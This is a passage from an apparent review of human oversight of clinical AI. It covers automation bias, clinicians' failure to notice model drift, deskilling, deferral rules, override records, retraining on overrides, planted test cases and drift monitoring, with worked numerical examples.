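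The largest of these experiments, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

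| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model did about four times as much harm as the ordinary model did good. A hospital's model would therefore do more harm than good if it behaved like the biased one for more than about 20% of patients and like the ordinary one for the rest. The confidence intervals are wide, so this is only a rough figure.

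The explanations were images that highlighted the part of the X-ray behind a prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these images showed the biased model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who looked closely could have seen that the prediction was unreliable, but explanations improved accuracy with the biased model by only 2.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations also added little when the AI's advice was accurate. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons in which an AI prediction raised their accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an explanation raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

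Clinicians who know that a model can be wrong may still miss its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy.

### Noticing that a model has got worse

A doctor may miss an occasional error and still be useful if she notices that a model has started to fail. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this with 30 practising doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of AI recommendations. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of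 the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and its picture also came from different recordings, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where the system was always wrong. They therefore overrode many wrong recommendations, but from the second block on they did worse than people who classified the same sounds without AI. Afterwards, only 12.5% of the participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly whether it had changed. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

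The participants never learned the correct answers during the test, so they could judge the system only by comparing it with their own hearing. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), participants saw after each decision whether the patient had recovered. In its two online experiments, 223 people who said they were doctors treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive, but the labels were meaningless.

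In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer for both was 50. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the right answer was zero, but the doctors still rated it at 67.6 and 47.2.

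The doctors' own treatment decisions made it harder to see that the drug was useless. In the second experiment, doctors treated on average about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and 16 of those recovered. About five of the seven untreated patients also recovered, and doctors had to compare the two recovery rates to discover that the drug had no effect. A long run of recoveries among treated patients looks like success unless someone asks what would have happened without treatment. Something similar can happen on a ward, where staff see what follows when they respond to an alert but rarely examine a comparable patient for whom no alert appeared.

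There are good reasons to interpret the results cautiously. The doctors' only information about the disease came from the AI and the screen, so it was sensible to give an expert system some credit. Nobody told them whether the system was validated or experimental. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, with labels not described as coming from AI, so people may be responding to any official-looking classification. Even so, trusting the labels at the start does not explain why the doctors rated a useless drug so highly after 60 patients.

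### Ignoring good advice

Clinicians also reject correct recommendations. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion and treats it as the opposite of automation bias. It can harm patients just as much, but it is harder to notice because a doctor who ignores a correct warning may seem to be exercising independent judgement.

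Participants in the heart-sound experiment both rejected correct recommendations and followed wrong ones. In the first block, the system was right 90% of the time, but participants scored 81%, lower than if they had accepted every recommendation. The same people later followed a failing system too often. This suggests that their problem was more in telling good recommendations from bad ones than in generally trusting the system too much or too little.

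Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI prediction and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not improve them consistently. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent evidence although both came largely from the same image.

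An invented example shows why the second mistake matters. Before anyone looks at the X-ray, a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. A shadow on the image multiplies those odds by four, making them 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. If the model's prediction rests only on the same shadow, its agreement adds no evidence. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 80%, though the evidence supports only 50%.

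Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist assisted by the AI. This is an argument for deferral, in which the system hands selected cases to a person and handles the rest itself. Deferral depends on knowing in advance which cases to give to the person and which to leave to the system.

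Clinicians need better information about which outputs to doubt, because telling them to be more sceptical will not solve the problem by itself. A more sceptical reviewer corrects more errors, which raises c in the override rule, but she also overturns more correct outputs, which raises w. If the model is right 90% of the time, a rise of one percentage point in w adds nine times as many mistakes as the same rise in c removes.

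### Whether a clinician and a model do better together

Researchers judge a clinician who works with a model either by whether she does better than she would alone, or by whether the pair does better than both the clinician alone and the model alone, which is called complementarity. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that the first standard can be very easy to meet. If the model is more accurate than the clinician, she can improve simply by accepting all its recommendations, and then it is unclear why she is involved, legal and ethical reasons aside.

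Many studies cannot address the second standard. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 67 of which compared clinicians' diagnoses with and without AI. Only 36 of those 67 also reported how the AI performed alone. About 86% of all the studies reported favourable results, but these included faster work and greater user acceptance, so the figure does not mean that 86% of clinician-AI pairs were more accurate.

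Liu and colleagues' analysis of 52 clinical studies is more informative. As Strong and colleagues summarise it, AI can improve clinicians' performance, but a clinician working with AI seldom does better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled experiments from many kinds of work and found the same pattern. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in tasks that involved making decisions. As the override arithmetic predicts, combining the two tended to improve performance when the person was initially better than the AI and to worsen it when the AI was better.

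In a trial that Sánchez describes, the large language model GPT-4 scored much higher on written diagnostic cases alone than doctors did with access to it, 92% against 76%. Doctors without GPT-4 scored 74%, and the difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be chance.

One explanation was that the doctors did not know how to use a chatbot well. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), therefore built a version of GPT-4 with a fixed procedure. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each suggested diagnosis. Seventy doctors took part, with the same kind of cases and the same scoring as the earlier trial. Their average scores were:

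| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors who saw their own analysis first, then the AI's | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

With the procedure, the doctors performed much better than they had without AI, but they did not outperform the AI alone. The differences between the AI and the two assisted groups were small enough to be due to chance. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to the design of their system. That is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned doctors to the two versions of GPT-4, and by the second trial many participants were using generative AI every week.

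The trial also recorded how doctors' scores changed when they saw the AI's analysis after completing their own. For decisions about the final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 52 of 146 cases, by a total of 102 points, and fell in 12, by a total of 13. The override arithmetic requires this comparison of gains and losses, which here strongly favours the doctors' revisions. But the comparison measures how much the AI improved the doctors' answers, so it doesn't show how much the doctors improved the AI's.

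In a 2026 trial in Kenya, AI support improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure. Recovery depends not only on the diagnosis but also on whether the right drug is available, whether the patient takes it and whether the illness would have cleared up anyway. A trial therefore needs many more patients to detect a change in recovery than a change in diagnosis.

The strongest results for clinicians using AI come from breast screening. Sánchez reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76), so the gain in detection did not hide extra missed cases. These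 results are compatible with the experiments with wrong suggestions, which show how an AI error affects a reader, because MASAI shows that with a good system and real patients the correct suggestions can outweigh those errors. MASAI had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added.

Pairing staff with a model can also be worthwhile without improving accuracy. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a randomised study in which staff working with AI checked cancer patients' eligibility for trials as accurately as staff who read the charts by hand, and in much less time.

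### Who should look first

If seeing the AI's answer biases a doctor, it seems sensible to make her commit to her own answer first. Psychologists call such techniques cognitive forcing because they force a person to think about the case before taking advice.

Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned half of their participants to classify each heart sound before seeing the system's recommendation. They expected this group to catch more errors, but overall the two groups did equally well. In the last block, in which the system was always wrong, 52% of this group's final answers were correct, compared with 65% in the group that saw the recommendation first.

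In that block the system contradicted a participant only when her first answer was right, so whenever she changed her answer to match the system's, she gave up a correct one. Participants may have done this because, as the system got worse, they lost confidence in their own first answers faster than they lost trust in the system, even though those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants blamed themselves for the disagreements because they had heard that the system was 96% accurate.

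In *From tool to teammate*, seeing the AI's analysis first made no significant difference to doctors' overall scores. Doctors who saw it first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps and took about a minute less per case, though the difference in time could be due to chance. The trial was designed to detect a difference of ten percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller one.

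It also showed that an AI asked for a second opinion may repeat the doctor's. The AI was instructed to analyse each case independently, but it could see the doctor's answer if she had given one. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when she had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. This repetition can make a doctor more confident in a mistake. A model that calculates a risk score from vital signs does not have this weakness unless its inputs also reflect the doctor's suspicions, as antibiotic orders did in the first Epic Sepsis Model.

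In some settings, it works well for clinicians to answer before they see the AI's output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten trainee radiologists read 112 mammography examinations, then looked again with AI. They changed their rating in only 9.7% of readings, and the share of suspicious findings they flagged rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. The study compared their ratings with expert opinion, not biopsy results, and every trainee looked twice, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

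Liu and colleagues' analysis seems to support the opposite order. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that simultaneous review, in which clinicians consider the AI's output alongside their own assessment, did better than a sequential hand-off, in which one party finishes and passes the case to the other. But a hand-off is different from asking the same doctor to answer twice. The studies do not yet support a general rule about who should look first. A hospital may still want an independent answer for other reasons, such as keeping clinicians in practice.

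### Deskilling

A reviewer can catch a model's errors only while she can still do the task herself. If she relies on the model for years and her own ability declines, she will correct fewer of its errors and be less able to manage when it is unavailable.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate the effects that such a decline involves. The immediate effect is what happens the first time a clinician uses the tool. The habituation effect is the difference between her results with the tool after long use and her results if she were using it for the first time on that same day. Together they make up the overall effect of having the tool:

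overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

If an alert improves decisions by five percentage points when it is new, but staff later become so used to it that they lose three of those points, its overall effect is two points, although a short trial would show five. The skilling effect is the difference between how a clinician who has used the tool decides once it is taken away and how she would have decided at the same date if she had never had it. A negative skilling effect is deskilling, and a positive one means that she has learned something from using the tool.

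Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance accounted for how people change with repeated use.

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI that marks possible growths on the screen helps doctors find adenomas while it is on. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez cites, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

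*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared how often 19 experienced doctors found adenomas without AI before and after their four Polish centres introduced it. In the three months before, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. If deskilling caused this fall of six percentage points, it did so within three months, which is fast for doctors who had each performed thousands of colonoscopies.

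A change in patients or working conditions could also have produced this result, because the study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may have examined each patient less thoroughly. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, a lower share than they had found without AI in the first. Since AI usually raises detection, something else had probably changed as well. Sánchez considers the finding a signal that needs further testing and says it does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

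Even if the fall was real, it could have had two causes. The doctors may have lost some of their ability to recognise adenomas, or they may have kept it but paid less attention because they had grown used to the AI alerting them. Practice would remedy the loss of ability, but the inattention might disappear after a few days without AI.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial design that could measure deskilling more reliably. Some clinicians would have the AI tool throughout, some would never have it, and others would start using it or lose it on different dates. Comparing clinicians who had just lost the tool with those who had never had it, in the same month and hospitals, would remove the effect of a busier season.

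Skills can also decline for reasons unrelated to AI. *Chest auscultation* notes that doctors were getting worse at listening to hearts and lungs before smart stethoscopes existed. It considers the greater risk to be that students with these devices will never learn the skill, whereas experienced doctors already have it and would lose it slowly. It also describes how the same devices could teach, if a competent clinician forms her own opinion and then checks it against the machine's answer.

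### From images and chatbots to risk scores

Most of these experiments used images or written cases. Of the 140 studies Strong and colleagues reviewed, 88 were about diagnostic interpretation and only 20 were about screening or triage, which are closer to what an early-warning score does. Some of the findings probably apply to risk scores, but others may not.

Researchers can check whether a suggestion about a mammogram was right, because the mammogram either shows a cancer or does not. But if the woman on the surgical ward has a risk score of 11%, nothing that happens to her overnight can prove the score wrong. A nurse can still notice that an oxygen reading is false or that the model lacks a fact. In the experiments, the people who listened to heart sounds had only the recording that the AI also had, whereas a nurse can look at the patient. The experiments may therefore underestimate how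 well bedside staff catch such errors.

Staff are likely to be much worse at noticing drift. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients whose predicted risk of deteriorating is 11%. If the model is well calibrated, she should expect about two to deteriorate. If drift has doubled the true risk to 22%, she should expect about four, but there is a one-in-three chance that she will see three or fewer. Most participants in the heart-sound experiment failed to notice a system that was wrong ten times in a row, so a doctor is unlikely to notice two extra patients spread over several weeks. The hospital has to look for drift in its pooled records.

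Clinicians' experience of errors also differs between these systems. The AI in the mammography experiment was right 70% of the time, and the heart-sound system was right 90% of the time at first. Most of the newer Epic model's sepsis alerts are false, so staff who receive them are more likely to develop alert fatigue than to follow every one. For patients who trigger an alert, the greater danger is probably that staff will rely on the model too little.

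Staff who rely on a model might watch patients less closely when it raises no alert, a danger similar to that of the missed cancers in the Nottingham study. Kaiser Permanente's mortality figures showed no sign of this, but ward nurses there do not see the scores. Where nurses do see scores, as in the CONCERN trial, a green icon could reassure them too much, though the trial's lower mortality suggests that any such harm was smaller than the benefit.

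Results with language models are harder to apply to risk scores. A chatbot gives reasons, criticises a doctor's diagnosis and answers her questions, and the improvement in *From tool to teammate* may have depended on that exchange. A risk score is a number, sometimes accompanied by a list of the inputs behind it. The doctor has less reasoning to challenge, but she is also less exposed to fluent explanations of wrong answers.

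The way a person collects data can change what a model predicts. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients by ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and it did not improve the operators' decisions about biopsies. Early-warning scores also depend on how staff collect the data. If a nurse estimates a breathing rate instead of counting it, the model starts with a wrong number, and a doctor who reviews only the score cannot see the mistake.

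## How to make human review effective

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in a *Lancet* viewpoint of June 2026 that much human review of healthcare AI is symbolic. They give three reasons why it fails, according to the abstract reproduced by HIFA. The first is that AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale. The second is that oversight relying on a single neutral reviewer misses harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, such as older women from an ethnic minority. The third is that clinicians work under constraints that stop them from questioning a model's output properly.

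More time would ease those constraints, but it would not help a reviewer see an inequity that appears only across thousands of patients, such as the racial disparity in Impact Pro's scores. A hospital therefore has to give each reviewer a realistic chance of catching an error and have someone check the pooled results for such patterns.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports a similar argument by W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, who thinks current oversight relies too much on individual clinicians to review every recommendation. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that clinicians in many poorer countries have too many patients for someone always to be free to review a system's output, so relying on such review is unrealistic and may even add to the risk.

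### Four conditions a hospital can check

In a 2026 commentary, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen identify four conditions for human judgement to protect patients. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, reviewers must understand the system, have enough time to examine what it produces, be allowed to disagree with it, and be able in practice to step in. A hospital can easily write all four into a policy without meeting any of them, so it should set a test for each that could show the condition is not met.

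| Condition | What the hospital can check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Ask reviewers what the model predicts, over what period, and for which patients it works badly | Nurses think that the score is the risk of death, but it also covers transfer to intensive care |
| Time | Compare the minutes available with the number of outputs, and log how long each one stays open | A doctor signs 40 ratings in ten minutes, or 15 seconds each |
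| Authority | Compare the work of accepting an output with the work of rejecting it | Accepting takes one click, but rejecting takes a written justification |
| Ability to intervene | Have staff try to stop an action on a test record, at night as well as by day | The cancel button works, but the laboratory has already received the order |

Reviewers need enough time for the number of outputs they receive. If a proper review takes three minutes and a nurse can spare 30 minutes in a shift, she can review ten outputs. If the software sends her 25, she must either leave 15 unread or spend 72 seconds on each. A log of how long each review takes is harder to interpret, because an experienced nurse may need only five seconds to recognise a false alert. But if she spends five seconds on nearly every output, the hospital should find out why.

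It is hard to give clinicians as much authority to override an AI as to follow it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who has more to explain, and more to fear, if she overrides the AI than if she follows it. A hospital can keep the override form short and ask for a reason when she accepts a high-stakes recommendation as well as when she overrides one, though it cannot remove her fear of being wrong.

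*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that a clinician must be able to continue safely when the system is unavailable. *Beyond Automation* adds that reviewers need independence, which a nurse may lack if her manager has a target for how many recommendations she accepts. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that patients should be able to find out who is accountable for a decision and ask a person to reconsider it. Such a request could prompt a careful second review of a case that the first reviewer approved in seconds.

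### What the reviewer should see

A doctor cannot tell from a score alone whether to trust it. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* argues that a doctor's final authority is not enough if she has no access to the model's uncertainty, the context in which it was trained, its performance in different groups of patients, or the reasons for its recommendation.

A predicted risk of 10% expresses uncertainty about the patient, but the doctor also needs to know how much evidence supports that figure. Suppose the hospital has tested the model on 4,000 patients like hers with that score, and 400 of them deteriorated. The true rate is then very probably between 9% and 11%. If it has tested the model on only 40 such patients, of whom four deteriorated, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 24%. In the second case, she has good reason to give more weight to her own examination.

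A reviewer should see the data behind the score, including when staff took each reading and which readings are missing. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes two patients whose readings are identical at one moment, although one is recovering and the other is getting worse. A model that uses only the latest readings makes the same prediction for both. A graph of the past 12 hours would let a doctor tell them apart at a glance.

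One small screen could show all of this for the woman on the surgical ward. It might show that her risk of intensive care or death within 24 hours is 11%, up from 4% an hour ago, mainly because of one low oxygen reading from a finger sensor. A nurse who reads this knows to check the sensor first. The screen might also show that her last blood count is from yesterday, and that about one in ten patients over 65 with similar scores deteriorated in the hospital's test of the model.

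The case for showing how the model reached its answer is weaker. Evans (2026) describes the research as inconclusive on whether such explanations make a system more useful to healthcare professionals or increase their trust in it. This fits the experiments in which explanations hardly helped doctors resist a biased model. Sokol and colleagues object more broadly to tools that give doctors a conclusion and then justify it, because the conclusion competes with the doctor's own reasoning. They prefer tools that help doctors reason. They offer an argument rather than trial evidence, but a hospital can act on part of it cheaply by making the patient's data at least as prominent as the score.

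### Choosing which cases a person reviews

Staff cannot give every output this much attention, and for many outputs it would do no good. Deferral limits their work to certain cases. To select these, a hospital can compare the expected loss, meaning the average harm from mistakes, under each arrangement. It should send a case to a person when

expected loss if the person decides + cost of the review < expected loss if the model decides

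Suppose software can call the emergency team by itself. The hospital counts an unnecessary call as a loss of 1 and a missed deterioration as a loss of 9, so the software calls the team whenever the risk is above 10%. For a patient whose risk is p, the expected loss is 9p if the software does nothing and 1 − p if it calls. A nurse who examines patients recognises 80% of those who will deteriorate and 80% of those who will not, so her expected loss is 9 × 20% × p + 20% × (1 − p). Each review adds a loss of 0.2 for her time.

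| Patient's risk | What the software would do | Expected loss if the software decides | Expected loss if the nurse decides, plus her time | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Nothing | 0.09 | 0.42 | Software |
| 11% | Call the team | 0.89 | 0.58 | Nurse |
| 60% | Call the team | 0.40 | 1.36 | Software |

At a 1% risk of deterioration, almost every patient is well, so the nurse would mostly add unnecessary calls. At 60%, her review would prevent some unnecessary calls, but she would also dismiss one in five of the patients who are deteriorating. She improves on the software only when the risk is between about 5% and 23%. The range also depends on how busy she is. If the harm from a review is 0.6 because she has to leave sicker patients to do it, no patient is worth sending to her.

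A nurse's accuracy will vary between patients. She would probably be more careful before dismissing someone with a 60% risk than someone with a lower risk, so a hospital would have to measure how accurate staff are at different levels of risk.

The model's estimate can also be wrong, and then the rule fails where a person is most useful. Suppose the model gives a patient a risk of 1%, but patients like her have a risk of 8%. The expected loss is then 0.72 for the software and 0.53 for the nurse, including the nurse's time, so the nurse should see her. The software will not refer her, because it calculates its own loss from the 1%. A hospital therefore needs a second rule that refers patients, whatever their score, if they have important data missing or belong to a group in which it has hardly tested the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*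 also recommends a clear way to escalate predictions that are uncertain or potentially unsafe.

CoDoC, a system that Google researchers and their partners published in 2023, is an early medical example of deferral. It compares the AI's scores and clinicians' opinions with the true diagnoses in past cases to learn at which scores the clinicians were more reliable than the AI. It then sends new cases with those scores to clinicians. Its developers tested it on past records from breast screening and tuberculosis diagnosis, so the results do not show how clinicians would behave if they saw only the deferred cases. MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, used a more cautious form of deferral with real patients. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the AI's score determined whether a second radiologist also read it.

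### Keeping a record of overrides

A useful override record includes the clinician's first judgement, the model's output, the final decision, the reason for any disagreement and the patient's outcome. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* also recommends recording which version of the system produced the output. It says records should let people reconstruct a decision later, and warns against documenting everything indiscriminately as a defence.

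Suppose a doctor and a model each answer a yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients, and they disagree about 100 of them.

| | Doctor kept her first answer | Doctor switched to the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Her first answer was right | 30 | 10 |
| The model's answer was right | 20 | 40 |

The doctor reaches the right answer for 70 of the 100 patients. She would have been right for 40 if she had always kept her first answer and for 60 if she had always accepted the model's, so this doctor and this model do better together. If the hospital recorded only her final decisions, it would see 50 overrides, 20 of them mistaken. It would not see the ten correct first answers she gave up, so it could not look for what those patients had in common.

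The override rate alone is of limited use. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. Hospitals usually treat such figures as evidence of alert fatigue or bad alerts. The paper treats overrides as some of the most valuable data a system produces, because an expert has considered a real patient and preferred a different action.

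A hospital can learn different things from an override, depending on the reason for it. Singh and colleagues distinguish five reasons, and most of their examples concern SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that reduce hospital admissions for heart failure.

| Reason | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient says he has stopped taking his medicines, but the record does not show it | The model's inputs |
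| Judgement | An experienced doctor rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is high | The recommendation |
| Workflow | There is no time to explain the drug at this visit | Nothing in the model |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The system's information about local rules |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on the drug, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist | Training and support |

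One record format has no field for the clinician's first judgement or stated reason, so the software has to infer the reason from patterns in the data. A hospital could instead ask clinicians for their reason, using a short menu that takes a few seconds. Answers about their own capability would probably be the least reliable, because few people want to tell their employer that they lack the confidence to prescribe a drug.

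Outcomes can also give a misleading picture of whether an override was correct. Suppose a doctor overrides the model's recommendation to prescribe a drug and refers the patient to a cardiologist instead, and the patient is hospitalised while waiting for the appointment. The delay may have caused this, or the patient may have been too ill for the drug to prevent it. If doctors tend to override the model for their sickest patients, overrides will appear harmful even when they are correct. Singh and colleagues therefore insist on statistical methods that make patients whose doctors overrode the model comparable with those whose doctors followed it before judging overrides by their results.

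### Retraining a model on its overrides

Developers can also use override records to retrain the model. Little research exists on systems that clinicians can correct after deployment. Das, Adams and Corva reviewed publications from 2020 to July 2025 and found only 15 studies that met their criteria among 3,466 records.

Retraining can go wrong if the model treats every override as a sign that its recommendation was bad. Suppose the software correctly recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor to 50 clinicians. Fifteen have experience with the drug and accept the recommendation, while the other 35 override it because they have never prescribed the drug. A model that counts all the responses equally will learn that the drug is a poor choice and stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias.

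The proposed remedy is to give more weight to clinicians skilled in the relevant field. In a simplified version, each experienced clinician counts as 1 and each inexperienced one as 0.3. The weighted total then favours the drug by 15 to 10.5, so the model keeps recommending it.

The same weights can entrench a shared mistake. Suppose the 15 experienced clinicians have all learned to refer too few patients to cardiologists, while the other 35 would refer the right number. Because the 15 have more combined weight than the 35, the model adopts their mistake, which it would not have done with equal weights. Singh and colleagues call this amplification bias. Their method also estimates a clinician's skill from how well the current model predicts her decisions. If a doctor is right and both the model and her colleagues are wrong, the method will lower its estimate of her skill and give her next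 override less weight.

If the software wrongly stops recommending cardiology referrals, the mistake is hard to discover. Clinicians cannot override a recommendation that never appears, so the record contains no new evidence against the change. The override rate falls, and the model appears stable. Meanwhile, the patients who needed a cardiologist get worse, which looks like the normal course of their disease.

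Singh and colleagues propose that developers reject a retrained model if the actions it favours are associated with worse outcomes in cases not used for training. They also propose comparing the model's recommendations with clinical guidelines, tracking which recommendations it has dropped, and occasionally reintroducing those for testing. The framework came out of work on a live system at the company Altitude, but its numbers are illustrative and the researchers have not yet reported whether its predictions hold. Until someone has tested such methods, a hospital would be safer having people read the override records and decide what to change than letting the model retrain itself on those records.

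### Planted test cases

A hospital can learn little from override records about the errors that clinicians accepted, especially if nobody ever learns the right answer. To measure how many errors its reviewers catch, a hospital can plant cases with known answers among the real ones. The mammography experiment used this method, with 12 wrong suggestions among 50. A hospital could do the same continuously with old records, replacing some of the model's outputs with wrong ones.

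It should plant correct outputs too, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Suppose a doctor corrects 40% of the planted errors (c) and overturns 5% of the correct outputs (w). The override rule can be rearranged to show how often the model must be wrong before her review improves accuracy:

e > w / (c + w) = 5% / 45% = 11%

If the model is wrong less often than that, and all errors are equally serious, the hospital should send the reviewer only selected cases or find out why she misses so much.

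A few planted cases are not enough to judge one doctor. A doctor who corrects 8 errors out of 20 could have a true correction rate from about 19% to 64%. If a whole department corrects 80 out of 200, the range narrows to about 33% to 47%. Pooled results also make it easier for the hospital to treat a low figure as a problem with the workload or the screen rather than blame individual doctors.

Hospitals can test reviewers with planted cases, but a fake alert on a ward could take a nurse away from a real patient. The method therefore suits staff who review records at a desk, such as Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses. The software must remove each planted case before anybody acts on it. Staff should know that the hospital plants cases, but not which ones are fake. Knowing may make them more careful, which is useful if the testing continues but inflates the results of a one-week test. Staff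 may also start to reject correct outputs if planted errors are far more common than real ones.

*Beyond Time Saved* suggests a less demanding check for AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a conversation with a patient. For about one note in 20, the doctor writes her own brief version before she looks at the draft, and the comparison reveals omissions that she would not notice in a routine review. A ward could do something similar with a risk score by having a nurse record her own estimate for one patient in 20 before she sees the model's. This would provide first judgements for the override record without requiring one for every patient, and it would keep nurses in practice at estimating risk.

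### Monitoring for drift

Clinicians who see only their own patients are unlikely to notice drift, so somebody has to look for it in pooled records. There is little tested guidance on how to do this. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 relevant sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it gave limited advice on what to measure. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* still lists as a research priority which measurements should trigger action.

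Clinicians may also have no formal role once a model is live. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. Yesil concludes that human oversight vanishes as soon as the software goes live, but the finding does not quite show this, because a hospital may have had arrangements that the study did not mention. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, most hospitals with predictive AI said they checked at least some of their models after deployment, though a committee or IT department can do this without asking the clinicians who use the models.

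AEGIS, a framework from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), sets fixed rules for monitoring a model, in place of vague promises. It separates the decision on whether a newly retrained version may go into use from the decision on whether to raise an alarm about the version already in use. The possible outcomes of the first decision are approval, conditional approval, clinical review and rejection. A hospital can therefore learn both that its current model is at risk and that it has no safe replacement.

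The researchers tested the rules on a sepsis model, using public records from two hospitals. They retrained the model repeatedly, first with more patients from the same hospital and then with data chosen or altered to cause problems. The drift score measures how much the new data differ from the old on a scale from 0 to 1.

| New data | Result | Decision on the new version | Alarm about the current version |
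|---|---|---|---|
| More patients from the same hospital | Sensitivity 74% to 75%, drift score 0 | Approve | No |
| Patients from the second hospital | Drift score 0.41 | Approve with conditions | No |
| Normal new data, but training data mixed with the other hospital's | Sensitivity 70.2%, down from 72.3% for the original model | Clinical review | No |
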